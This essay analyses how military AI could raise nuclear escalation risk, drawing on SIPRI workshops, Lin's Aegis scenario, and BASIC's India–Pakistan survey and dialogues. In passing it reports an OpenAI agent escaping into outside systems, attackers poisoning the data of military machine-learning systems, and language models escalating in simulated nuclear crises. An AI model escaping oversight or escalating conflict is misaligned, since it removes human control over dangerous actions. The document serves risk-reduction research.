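The filter is a difficult case for the moratorium. Saltini puts sensor data analysis in the moderate category but warns that an opaque vision model could be very risky if a government used it to analyse satellite images. Officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same program. The language model is easier to classify, because suggesting courses of action in a crisis has a high impact, but it may be an ordinary office program that nobody thought of as nuclear equipment.

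Independent inputs would help only if the leader learned that they disagreed. Here the radar worked and the analyst reported the lack of confirmation, but the warning that reached the leader omitted it. Audits of the satellite software would not have found this fault. A fail-safe review might have, if the reviewers had traced a practice warning from the satellite to the leader's desk and included the adviser's software.

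None of the three proposals gives the leader more time. Gryazin argues for measures that do, such as taking weapons off high alert, which lengthens the time needed to launch them, and reliable hotlines, which let a leader ask the other side what is happening. In this example, ten more minutes might have been enough for radar to show that no missiles were coming.

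## Using scenarios to examine AI in conventional forces

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with 117 small drones in Operation Spider Web. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI paper (Wan 2026), reports that Ukraine had used AI to train the drones and that each cost at most a few thousand dollars. The attack did an estimated $7 billion of damage. Ukraine was apparently targeting the long-range bombers that fire cruise missiles at it, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the aircraft it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, although officials did not.

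Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. This promise limits how a government decides to use its own nuclear weapons, but it does not restrict conventional attacks on a rival's bombers, satellites or command centres. Fear of losing these could lead the rival to consider nuclear use. Spider Web is better evidence of what cheap conventional weapons can do to nuclear forces than of what AI can do. Ukraine had smuggled the drones close to the airfields, so the attack's success owed much to surprise.

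That same month SIPRI published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. They ask whether military AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of nuclear escalation, and leave the question open. Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent (a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to) or accidental (caused by a mistake or an unauthorised act). The paper focuses on AI outside nuclear systems and describes several ways it could lead to any of the three.

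### Systems with both conventional and nuclear uses

Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect conventional as well as nuclear missile attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire short-range missiles that may carry either type of warhead. If an enemy attacks such a system for a purely conventional reason, its owner may think a nuclear attack has begun. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of a state that uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system supporting both kinds of forces. The victim then responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

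This danger is much older than AI. Wan points out that analysts worried during the cold war that conventional operations could convince a government that a strike on its leaders was imminent, leading it to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. AI makes the problem worse if it makes such attacks easier, or if either side believes it does. The recent escape of an OpenAI agent into outside systems makes the cyberattack in the example more plausible than it was in 2025.

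AI systems also have less familiar weaknesses. An attacker can feed a machine-learning system altered data so that it misjudges a threat, extract sensitive information from a model, or disable the system at a crucial moment. Spies and saboteurs have always tried similar things. But a radar operator usually notices jamming, while an analyst whose software has received subtly altered images may see nothing wrong.

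### Advice to commanders

Armed forces use AI to organise information, predict events and recommend actions. Even software that only displays information can influence a decision through what it puts first, how it phrases things and what it leaves out. For example, a summary could report that an adversary's missile units have left their bases but omit that they do so every autumn.

Software can reliably predict outcomes that depend on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but it is much less reliable at inferring what somebody intends. Chernavskikh and Palayer consider this limitation especially serious because nuclear deterrence depends on intentions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that even AI that is working normally could flood leaders with information and speed up a spiral of escalation.

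Chernavskikh and Palayer acknowledge that excessive trust in machines is an old military problem, and cite the American Patriot air defence system. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. AI could spread this risk much further through a government. A Patriot battery does one job, while a general-purpose language model answers questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and an intelligence analyst, a general and a minister may all consult it on the same day.

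Chernavskikh and Palayer also argue that AI cannot exercise doubt or recognise the taboo on using nuclear weapons, at least for now. That claim is too strong for current models, which can express uncertainty and explain the taboo at length. It matters more whether a model expresses doubt when it is wrong.

The same bad advice would be more dangerous in some countries than in others. Russia and the United States keep weapons on alert, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require a collective decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several people's approval at critical points before any nuclear use. This would help only if those people did not all rely on the same AI assessment, and a government planning to launch on warning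 may think it lacks the time.

### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

Counterforce weapons can destroy an adversary's military forces, including the nuclear weapons it would use to retaliate. AI can help find submarines and mobile launchers, and it can guide drones without a radio link. These capabilities give the weaker state a reason to fire early, and they may also embolden the stronger one to attack forces it would previously have left alone.

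Chernavskikh and Palayer doubt that large, varied arsenals will become vulnerable soon. Even after finding the submarines, missile silos and airbases, an attacker would need a great many weapons to destroy them. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are in more danger. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and each attempt is independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers in an arsenal of 20. Against 200, its chance is roughly one in 30,000, and about ten launchers would probably survive. However, the attempts might not be independent. A cyberattack that cut communications with every launcher would threaten a large arsenal too.

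Fear can also change policy in peacetime. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 says that an aerospace attack by drones, as well as by aircraft or missiles, could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer attribute the mention of drones to Russian concern about drone incursions during the war in Ukraine. In 2020 SIPRI's researchers had found no case in which AI by itself had changed a country's nuclear posture. The Russian revision is not quite such a case, because the doctrine refers to drones, not to AI, and Wan describes the wider revision as an attempt to deter NATO and the West.

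Strategists have worried about this risk from counterforce weapons since the early cold war. The largest change may be that more states can pose it, since many could afford 117 drones but few can build a fleet of stealth bombers. SIPRI's 2020 finding that AI alone was unlikely to cause nuclear use still fits Spider Web, where the danger lay in what Russia might conclude about Ukraine's aims and Western involvement.

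### A missile launch that China could misread

At a Pugwash conference in November 2025, Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who co-wrote the article with Slovic, gave a detailed example of entanglement. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) argues that nuclear command has never been isolated from other systems, so AI failures in missile defence, commercial satellites or power supplies can affect it.

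Lin's example is Aegis, a highly automated system that American warships use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. One of its interceptors, the SM-3, hits ballistic missiles in space. In February 2008 the US Navy used an SM-3 to destroy a failing American satellite. According to Lin, the Navy changed the software and added instruments but did not modify the missile. Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, has been integrating AI into it. There is no political commitment to keep a human in the loop for anti-satellite attacks. Lin finds it easy to imagine a Chinese early-warning satellite detecting an AI-driven SM-3 launch and China taking it for an attack on a satellite.

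Lin does not spell out the steps in between, but they might go like this. During a crisis over Taiwan, the AI in Aegis mistakes a harmless object for a ballistic missile, and the ship fires an SM-3. The Chinese satellite detects the heat of the launch. Chinese analysts look for a ballistic missile that the Americans could be trying to stop, find none, and conclude that the target is a Chinese satellite. If China uses that satellite to communicate with its forces, its leaders may suspect that a larger attack is coming. They send mobile nuclear launchers out of their bases as a precaution, and American analysts report that China is preparing to strike.

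The early-warning satellite would probably be safe. The satellite that the Navy destroyed in 2008 was about 250 kilometres up, while early-warning satellites commonly orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, far beyond an SM-3's reach. Satellites in low orbits, such as many that photograph the ground, would be at risk. Chinese analysts know this, so they would have little reason to think the Americans were trying to blind their missile warning, though they could still fear for the satellites in low orbits.

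The events in this scenario could also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. AI could make a similar mistake harder to stop, because the ship might fire sooner, and harder to explain. If Beijing called to ask why the ship had fired, American officers might not know. China is also integrating AI into the management of its warships, according to a SIPRI analysis cited by the Irregular Warfare Center, so a similar misunderstanding could start on the Chinese side.

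Lin offers six conditions that make AI in a nuclear setting less risky:

- the stakes are low;
- companies already use AI for something similar;
- a person has time to check the output;
- someone could compare the output with the facts, at least in principle;
- people can turn off the AI and keep the rest of the system running;
- there is a way to limit the damage if it fails.

He tentatively scores nuclear command functions against six conditions. Day-to-day management of the weapons meets all six, but decision-making on their use meets only the condition about companies, and he has a reservation about that.

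Lin wrote the list for nuclear command, but it also applies to conventional weapons that could affect nuclear command. The imagined Aegis launch does poorly against the list because the stakes are high, the crew has little time, and nobody can undo an interception. It does meet one condition, because whether a missile is approaching is a question of fact, and a second sensor could help answer it. Lin calls the list the start of a discussion and does not say how many conditions are enough.

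Lin considers a verifiable agreement on AI in nuclear command unlikely, partly because Russian and Western ideas of what counts as AI differ greatly. He suggests instead limiting weapons that shorten warning times, such as anti-satellite weapons, submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories, and weapons that strike the ground from space. Governments with more time would feel less pressure to use AI. Other countries can also observe tests of these weapons, but not tests of software. However, a ban on anti-satellite weapons would not prevent the misunderstanding in Lin's own example, because the United States would keep the SM-3 for missile defence.

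### SIPRI's workshop of September 2025

Diplomats and experts discussed the question Chernavskikh and Palayer had left open at a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm on 22 and 23 September 2025. SIPRI wanted the three scenarios to lead to specific measures to reduce the risks. Researchers from its programmes on weapons of mass destruction and on the governance of AI led the sessions, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the event.

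SIPRI does not say which seven of the nine nuclear-armed states were represented, though it had named the countries represented at the earlier workshops. If North Korea was absent again, only one other nuclear-armed state was missing, and it could have been Russia. Not naming the countries may have made it easier for some experts to attend.

SIPRI also announced a publication that would draw on the workshop, but its February and June 2026 newsletters do not list one among the new publications. Wan's January 2026 paper belongs to a separate project with a different funder, so it is not the announced publication. SIPRI's announcement does not describe the three scenarios or the participants' conclusions, so the workshop adds no public evidence on whether AI creates new risks.

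### Building a scenario exercise

In a scenario exercise, organisers invent a crisis and reveal it to the participants in stages. At each stage the participants decide what their country would do. They often work in teams that receive different information, as real governments do, and compare their reasoning afterwards. A convenor could turn Lin's example into an exercise like this:

| Stage | The American team learns | The Chinese team learns |
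|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aegis reports an incoming ballistic missile | Nothing unusual |
| 2 | The ship has fired an SM-3 | A US ship has fired an SM-3, but no ballistic missile is in flight |
| 3 | The object was harmless, and nobody can explain the error | A Chinese satellite in low orbit has stopped transmitting |
| 4 | Chinese nuclear launchers are leaving their bases | American forces in the region have gone on alert |

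The comparison afterwards is the most useful part. The Americans may not have realised how an attempted interception looks when there is no target. The Chinese can say what explanation they would have believed, and from whom. Both sides could then work out what a notification or hotline message would need to contain. Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend using scenarios for this purpose and to help set training standards, so that operators learn to check AI recommendations against other sources and challenge them.

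The results are a poor guide to how likely a war is, because the organisers control the story. In the table, the silent satellite at stage 3 is a coincidence unrelated to AI or the SM-3. Without it, the Chinese team might decide that the Americans had made a mistake and wait. A report that "most teams escalated" would therefore be better evidence of the plot's effect than of AI's.

In a study at King's College London, three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played out simulated nuclear crises. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports "nuclear signalling" in 95 per cent of the games, although its opening sentence describes these as nuclear strikes, which are very different. According to a summary on the Italian website Astrid, GPT-5.2 was relatively restrained in open-ended crises but behaved differently when the researchers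 added a deadline. A deadline may also influence human participants, even if the organiser sets it only to keep to a schedule.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. It favors concrete scenarios, including a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, that incorporate lessons from exercises with human players. Concrete detail makes it easier for specialists to object that a ship or a ministry would not behave as the script assumes, but it can also make an unlikely story convincing.

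Organisers may have a reason to give AI a large role in their scenarios. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists the Carnegie Corporation and the Future of Life Institute among the funders of research on AI and nuclear war. Carnegie paid for SIPRI's workshop, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the Normandy talks. This does not show that either convenor slanted its work, but organisers of a workshop about AI would seem unlikely to choose a scenario in which AI turned out not to matter.

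A convenor could test whether AI makes a difference by running the same crisis twice, once with an AI system giving the warning and once with a human analyst giving it. Different groups would have to play each version, since people who had already seen the plot would behave differently. A workshop has too few people for this test to be conclusive. Suppose four groups play each version, and three escalate with AI but only one without it. If AI made no difference and four of the eight groups were going to escalate anyway, at least three of those four would still end up in the AI version by chance about a quarter of the time.

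Experts are also imperfect substitutes for leaders, because they are well rested and nobody will die if they are wrong. Some may take risks they would never take in office, while others may be more cautious than a frightened president with two minutes to decide. Experts are more reliable on narrower questions, such as who in their government would receive a warning and which explanations officials there would find suspicious.

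Assumptions about AI go out of date quickly. A scenario from September 2025 may assume that AI cannot do things it now does routinely. Convenors could state what the AI in a scenario can do, then vary those capabilities. If Aegis made fewer mistakes, a launch without a target would become less likely, but China might worry more about how well American forces could find its missile launchers. Participants who see only one version could miss that better AI can reduce one danger while increasing another.

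### Preparing for crises across several domains

Wan's paper of January 2026 covers a wider range of crises, in which states act on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in computer networks and through the media, often in several domains at once. He includes AI-generated disinformation, citing the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025. Many such crises have little or no precedent. If one state manoeuvres close to another's satellite without notice, the two states, or ministries within the same government, may disagree about how serious this is.

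Wan wants each nuclear-armed state to work with its ministries, allies and industry to identify what now threatens strategic stability. He thinks governments too often call the new risks unpredictable, which lets them avoid examining their own doctrines and weapons programmes.

He also wants states with and without nuclear weapons to map possible crises together. They would tell each other which systems they value most and which actions they would consider especially escalatory, and experts outside government could take part. The discussion would have to go beyond nuclear command to the wider setting in which leaders make nuclear decisions. Governments may be reluctant, because a list of a country's most valued systems would also help an enemy choose targets.

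Wan proposes starting the more detailed talks, such as those on what counts as a proportionate response, among like-minded states. This is realistic because allies already hold exercises together, but they may all make the same wrong assumption about Moscow. After Spider Web, the urgent question was how Russians interpreted an attack on their bombers, and a group of NATO countries could only have guessed. Unofficial talks that include Russians could test such guesses much earlier than Wan's sequence would.

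Wan's most practical proposal is to update existing agreements. Several countries have agreements on avoiding incidents at sea, and in 2021 Norway and Russia extended theirs to cover remotely operated deep-sea vehicles. Wan suggests reviewing others, including a 1989 agreement between Moscow and Washington on preventing dangerous military activities. He would also build on talks in 2021 in which Russia and the United States discussed putting each other's nuclear command systems off limits to cyberattack. This would give negotiators a starting point, and rules about behaviour avoid the problem of inspecting software. But Norway and Russia made their change before the invasion of Ukraine, so it does not show that Russia and a NATO country could agree on such changes now.

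Wan's remaining proposals concern institutions. Regional organisations, some of which already have contact points for cyber incidents, could discuss the combined effects of incidents in different domains. Governments could involve companies more regularly, since companies can directly affect military operations, as SpaceX has in Ukraine. Nuclear treaties could also have a system for reviewing new technology, which the NPT lacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention's scientific advisory board could serve as a model.

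Wan described the 2026 NPT review conference as a pivotal opportunity to begin, but it ended without consensus. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House is more hopeful about smaller steps. It thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than those on other nuclear or AI questions, and it is starting a project to identify measures that Washington and Beijing might accept.

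SIPRI has continued to hold its own meetings. In February 2026 it and a Chinese partner held a closed workshop in Beijing on space and strategic stability, where a case like Lin's would have been relevant. SIPRI lists participants from seven countries, including China and the United States but not Russia. On 17 and 18 November 2026 it brought together experts and policymakers to discuss escalation in the Euro-Atlantic region. SIPRI (2026) reports that they considered the role of companies in conflicts and how communication channels could reduce risk, but does not say whether any Russians attended.

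## Running talks between Indian and Pakistani experts

India and Pakistan share a long, partly disputed border, and their governments have had little regular contact since 2008, when India froze a peace process after the terrorist attack on Mumbai. A ballistic missile can fly between the two countries in under ten minutes, compared with about half an hour between Russia and the United States. Unofficial talks therefore have to cover a crisis in which leaders would have very little time to correct a mistake.

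Concern about automation in South Asia predates the nuclear tests India and Pakistan held in 1998. In 1988 an Indian minister warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that advanced computers and sensors could leave nuclear command systems "increasingly automated".

### What the Colombo authors feared

SIPRI's February 2019 workshop in Colombo led to a volume with eight contributors: two Indians, one Pakistani, two Sri Lankans, two Russians and a researcher from the Netherlands. According to its editor, Topychkanov, the contributors did not expect AI to cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future. But most thought it could upset the balance between India and Pakistan.

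Pakistan protects its nuclear weapons by hiding and moving them. Saima Aman Sial, of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, voiced the Pakistani fear that AI would help Indian surveillance find these weapons and help accurate conventional missiles destroy them. India was also buying the Russian S-400 air defence system, working on its own missile defences and extending the range of its cruise missiles. In March 2019 it tested an anti-satellite weapon. Pakistan might respond with more mobile launchers, and both countries might keep their weapons closer to launch. Sial noted that beliefs about a rival's AI could shape a state's nuclear posture, a point also made in SIPRI's final report.

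The Indian authors wrote more about what AI could do for India. Kritika Roy, of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, described uses in surveillance, maintenance and cyber defence. She thought India's cautious procurement would keep AI out of its most critical weapons for many years, but acknowledged that AI could give a false impression of a rival's capabilities and so lead to a pre-emptive strike. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired rear admiral, wanted "robotic sentinels" to guard India's borders with less risk to its soldiers.

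Other contributors gave reasons to oppose such sentinels. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer in Colombo, called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which would rule out any sentinel that fired by itself. Topychkanov warned that a sentinel could report an attack that was not happening, with no time for anyone to check, and that the other army could take a sentinel's arrival in a disputed area as preparation for an assault.

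The authors also disagreed about remedies. Some wanted a binding international treaty, while others thought regional confidence-building measures were more feasible. Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan researcher, suggested that China, India and Pakistan set up nuclear risk-reduction centres and agree on rules to prevent incidents at sea, as Moscow and Washington had done. Sial, Topychkanov and the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich all recommended a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine that would cover AI. Unofficial talks among the three countries already existed, but Topychkanov found that they avoided nuclear weapons and emerging technology.

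Some participants in Colombo doubted that terrorists would use faked videos or corrupted data to provoke a war. Meegoda worried more about groups outside government. If one of them disabled a power station with a cyberweapon, the victim might blame the rival state. Convincing fakes have since become easy to make, so the participants' doubt is harder to sustain.

Two Indian essays and one Pakistani essay are too few to show what experts in either country generally think. But when BASIC questioned a larger group five years later, it found a similar contrast between Indian interest in AI's uses and Pakistani fear of its effects.

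### BASIC's survey of 44 experts

BASIC ran a project on new military technology in South Asia in 2024 and 2025, with money from the British government's Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre. The project consisted of a survey followed by two dialogues. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) presents the results.

In July and August 2024 BASIC sent the survey to 109 experts, divided about equally among Indians, Pakistanis and people from outside the region. It received 44 replies, from 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 others. They rated the effect of 11 technologies on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), with 4 as neutral. They gave separate scores for the effect on preventing crises and on managing crises that had already started. The table gives the average prevention scores for the four uses of AI and for two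 kinds of missile technology.

| Technology | Indians | Pakistanis | Others | Gap between Indians and Pakistanis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for command, communications, intelligence and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| AI for weapons and their effects | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
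| Ballistic missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

The Indian and Pakistani experts largely agreed about AI. Both groups rated information warfare lowest of the four uses, because a faked video or propaganda campaign could start a crisis. Both rated AI for command and surveillance as neutral on average, perhaps because better information could either calm a leader or reveal a target.

The Indian and Pakistani experts disagreed much more about hypersonic missiles and missile defence, in which India is well ahead. Repussard and colleagues suggest that experts may judge a weapon more kindly if their own country has it. But the outsiders gave hypersonic missiles almost the same score as the Indians did, and only the Pakistanis' score differed much. That difference need not be a bias, because Pakistanis have good reason to worry more than Norwegians about fast missiles that could reach Pakistan.

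Information warfare was also the only technology in which each side thought the other was ahead. Governments publicize their missiles but not their propaganda, so experts hear mostly about the rival's propaganda. A participant at one of the later dialogues suggested that this belief could make an agreement easier, since both sides would expect to gain from limits.

The survey has serious limitations. BASIC already knew many of the respondents or found them through its contacts, so they were probably more willing than most experts to talk to the other side. Invited Pakistanis were also more likely than Indians to reply, though the report is wrong to say they were twice as likely. An average across both countries would therefore lean towards Pakistani opinion, so it is better to read the two groups' answers separately.

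The groups are small as well. If one of the 13 Indians had answered 1 instead of 4, the Indian average would have fallen by more than 0.2, the size of the gap on information warfare. Respondents could also skip questions, so some averages may rest on fewer people. The report does not give the spread of the answers. If they typically differed from their group's average by 1.5 points, chance would often produce a gap of about half a point between groups of this size. The gap on AI weapons would then mean very little, the gap on missile defence would be borderline, and only the gap on hypersonic missiles would be fairly hard to explain by chance.

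Repussard and colleagues also describe a "maturity-perception effect", in which respondents tended to give worse scores to more developed technologies. All three groups gave their best scores to quantum technology for communications and surveillance, which neither country is close to using. The pattern is plausible, because people can imagine any benefit they like from something that does not exist yet. But it rests on only 11 technologies, and missiles with several independently targeted warheads did not fit it. India and Pakistan are about equally advanced in these missiles, which may be why respondents found them less alarming.

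### The dialogues in Manama and Istanbul

BASIC then invited Indian and Pakistani experts, along with current and former officials, to Manama in November 2024 to discuss the survey's findings. The participants chose five of the 11 technologies, including AI for information warfare and AI for cyber operations. They feared that AI would speed up cyberattacks and leave leaders less time to decide, but thought it could also detect intrusions and expose false information before anyone acted on it.

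One exchange showed why explaining intent may not reassure a rival. A participant said their country was developing quantum computing to protect itself from cyberattacks, so the other side had nothing to fear. A participant from the other country replied that the same technology would also make cyberattacks more effective. Repussard and colleagues call the first participant's assumption a "peaceful/defensive self-image", in which people who know they mean no harm expect their rival to know it too.

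The same problem affects missile defence. India regards its interceptors as protection, while Pakistan fears that India could attack first and then use them to stop the few Pakistani missiles that survived. Pakistan has therefore worked on missiles with several warheads, which could overwhelm the interceptors. India sees those missiles as a threat, so each side's precautions give the other a reason to take more.

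Foreign technology makes both sides more suspicious. Pakistanis worry that the United States is giving India advanced technology, including AI and quantum systems, that could undermine Pakistan's ability to retaliate. Indians worry that China is doing the same for Pakistan. When BASIC held a second dialogue in Istanbul in February 2025, participants suggested that Pakistan may have less access to Chinese technology than people assume. If so, India could be arming against Chinese help that Pakistan has never received. The participants couldn't settle the matter because the contracts are secret and BASIC had invited only Indians and Pakistanis.

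The absence of experts from other countries was a weakness. A Chinese expert could have explained what China is unwilling to sell, and an American could have described the conditions attached to technology for India. Russians could have helped too, since Russia supplied India with the S-400 and developed the BrahMos cruise missile with it. SIPRI's workshop in Colombo had included Russians, two of whom wrote for its volume. BASIC's narrower format probably left more time for the dispute between India and Pakistan, but participants could only guess about the supplier countries.

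Indian participants in Istanbul said that their country's new weapons were a response to China. Even if Pakistanis believed this, it would not reassure them much, because India could use many of the same weapons against Pakistan. In Ladakh, for example, Indian forces face both Chinese troops and Pakistani-held territory within a few hundred kilometres. If India tried to reassure Pakistan by promising to keep a new missile out of range of it, India might be unable to use the missile where it expects to fight China, which could leave it more exposed to Chinese pressure.

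Participants also disagreed about the cause of the distrust. Some thought each country was mistaking the other's fear for aggression, in which case explanations and contact should help. Others thought the two countries had incompatible aims, so secrecy was a sensible precaution and a government that dropped it to build trust could put itself in danger.

Participants on both sides agreed more firmly on nuclear command and opposed ever removing people from the process. They also feared that AI advising a leader might recommend escalation to "win" the crisis.

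### The Istanbul proposals

Two Pakistanis, Rabia Akhtar and Adil Sultan, and two Indians, Ruhee Neog and Hina Pandey, wrote up the Istanbul proposals together. Sultan had spent more than 14 years in the military organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pandey had been a consultant to the Indian foreign ministry's disarmament division. They knew what officials were likely to reject and warned that their proposals would be hard to carry out while relations were so poor.

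#### Extending the 1988 agreement to cyberattacks

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every year on 1 January they exchange lists of the sites covered. Repussard and colleagues count 34 consecutive exchanges by 2025, so the practice survived the 1999 Kargil war, the Mumbai attack and the air strikes of 2019.

The agreement does not explicitly cover cyberattacks. Participants suggested adding a promise not to use them against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or the satellites that support it. Some also wanted to protect important civilian data centres. A related idea at Manama was that each government should notify the other of suspected cyber threats and consult it immediately after an incident.

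This proposal largely avoids the problem with China, an advantage the participants did not mention. India could promise to leave Pakistan's command system alone without giving up anything it needs against Chinese forces. India would also benefit, since a Pakistani leader who trusted the communications would have less reason to fire early.

But a promise about computers is harder to define and check than a promise about buildings. The 1988 agreement has no inspections, and critics already question whether the lists include every military site. A reactor is visible from space, though, and everyone would know if one were bombed. An intrusion into a command network may leave no obvious trace, and a government that finds one may be unable to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to disable the system. Neither government would want to give the other a list of its command networks. A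 general ban on interfering with nuclear command would avoid the need for lists, but the two sides could then disagree about which systems it protected.

#### Using the military hotline

The Indian and Pakistani armies' directors general of military operations have a hotline, which they moved to a fibre-optic link under a 2005 agreement. In 2021 they issued a joint statement renewing the ceasefire along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Participants in Istanbul suggested using the hotline to discuss concerns about AI, or setting up a separate one for cyber and nuclear incidents.

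The existing line is the more practical choice because the officers already use it and their governments accept it. If an Indian air-defence program mistook a flock of birds for drones and fired a missile that landed in Pakistan, the Indian officer could call at once to say the launch was an error. But that officer would have to know the software was at fault, and the Pakistani officer would have to believe the explanation.

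Earlier BASIC research identified two obstacles to using the hotline. A government may suspect that its rival is using it to deceive, and leaders may avoid calling because they fear looking weak. Routine peacetime calls about AI would ease the fear of looking weak by making a call less of a signal. They would do less to ease suspicion, because a country mounting a surprise attack would also say that its launch was a mistake.

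#### Pledging human control, and who should go first

Participants considered separate declarations by India and Pakistan that people would stay in control of nuclear command and of warfare that uses AI. The American and Chinese presidents had made a narrower joint statement about nuclear use three months earlier. India and Pakistan would not have to trust or inspect each other, and a declaration about nuclear launch would match what both already said they wanted.

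Some participants objected that such declarations were not politically viable unless the P5 made them first. Their concern about fairness was reasonable, because the five powers have more advanced military AI, and India and Pakistan could disadvantage themselves by restraining technologies that the others continued to develop freely. India in particular would not want to accept limits that China had refused.

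This objection is strong for limits on conventional weapons but much weaker for a promise about nuclear launch, which would not stop India from buying any drone or sensor it needs against China. Every P5 state except Russia had already affirmed human control over nuclear use in some form. If India and Pakistan waited for all five, Moscow could delay a South Asian arrangement that has little to do with Russia. Akhtar and colleagues themselves thought the P5 were unlikely to take the lead, because the Western members and the others distrust each other too much.

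Participants suggested ways to avoid the question of who would make the promise first. The P5 could admit India and Pakistan to their discussions on nuclear risk, and all seven could make it together. Or the Non-Aligned Movement, to which both countries belong, could demand it of every nuclear-armed state. The two governments showed little sign of moving in December 2025, when neither voted for the UN General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear command.

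The participants recognised that a declaration would not remove the risks from AI that only advises leaders. They also discussed a regional ban on fully autonomous weapons, but India and Pakistan would have to agree on what "fully autonomous" meant and on whether the ban would apply in territory that both claim.

#### Setting up a joint working group

The fourth proposal was a joint working group of technical experts and policymakers that would deal only with new military technologies. Its first task would be to agree on terms. In Istanbul, some participants used "emerging technology" to mean only new inventions, while others included older technology with new military uses.

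Akhtar and colleagues suggest as a model the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from the two countries met to sort out questions about compliance with their arms control agreements. The comparison is limited because the commission was official and had specific treaties to interpret, while the South Asian group would be unofficial and would start without any agreement on AI. The group might do better to begin with a narrow problem, such as what each army needs to know when a drone crosses the border by accident.

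The group could still be the easiest proposal to start, since it needs only a convenor, some money and governments that let people attend. Akhtar and colleagues think it would need political support to last. They also want Indian and Pakistani think tanks to work together directly, through joint papers and online meetings, so that contact does not depend on a foreign organisation's next grant.

### What the conflict of May 2025 changed

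BASIC published these proposals in April 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May it launched missile and air strikes that it called Operation Sindoor. Both countries then used missiles and large numbers of drones. On 10 May the two countries' directors general of military operations agreed by telephone to stop firing.

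The conflict tested the idea behind much of BASIC's work, that India and Pakistan could rely on each other's restraint in a crisis. A participant in Manama had called this a "culture of restraint", and others there expected it to continue. The fighting ended after four days without nuclear use, but Farwa Aamer of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues that events moved too fast for measured restraint and that only American intervention stopped the conflict from escalating into a wider war. She points out that India denies any outside role and that the region has no functioning system for managing crises.

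Both accounts can be partly true, because American pressure may have worked only on governments that already wanted to stop. Repussard and colleagues had asked a month earlier how far luck explained the peaceful end of previous crises, and one more crisis is not enough to tell. They had also noticed that each side's confidence that it could control escalation seemed to let each crisis go further than the last, and the fighting in May 2025 fits this pattern.

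The conflict also affected the individual proposals. The final telephone call is good evidence that the military hotline can work during a war. It is weaker evidence that the hotline would work in an incident involving AI, since the officers were arranging a ceasefire and did not have to explain what a machine had done. The conflict probably made a joint working group harder to support in public, but the widespread use of drones gave the group a more urgent subject.

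In an article for BASIC, two Indian experts, Ambuj Sahu and the retired brigadier Arun Sahgal, argue that the operation established a lasting new doctrine for responding to Pakistan. Pakistani participants in BASIC's dialogues had feared that India, because of its technological lead, would expect Pakistan to back down in a crisis. If India now intends to answer every major terrorist attack with force, Pakistan has more reason to worry about Indian surveillance and missiles, and to doubt assurances that they are meant for China.

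Communication was already poor that spring. At a conference in Islamabad on nuclear deterrence and emerging technology, a writer for the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares repeatedly heard concerns that there were fewer opportunities for dialogue and that crisis channels were unreliable. The organisation's *From Stockholm to Islamabad* argues that non-governmental groups can help when official contact breaks down, and that people need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis begins.

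### Talks after the conflict

Unofficial meetings resumed within about two months. The Financial Express' *India, Pakistan 'held backchannel talks' after Op Sindoor* (2026), citing the Hindustan Times, reports at least four by April 2026. Two were track 1.5 meetings and two were track 2, the latest of them in Doha in February. That month, BASIC also brought Indian and Pakistani participants to Bahrain for two dialogues with two crisis simulations.

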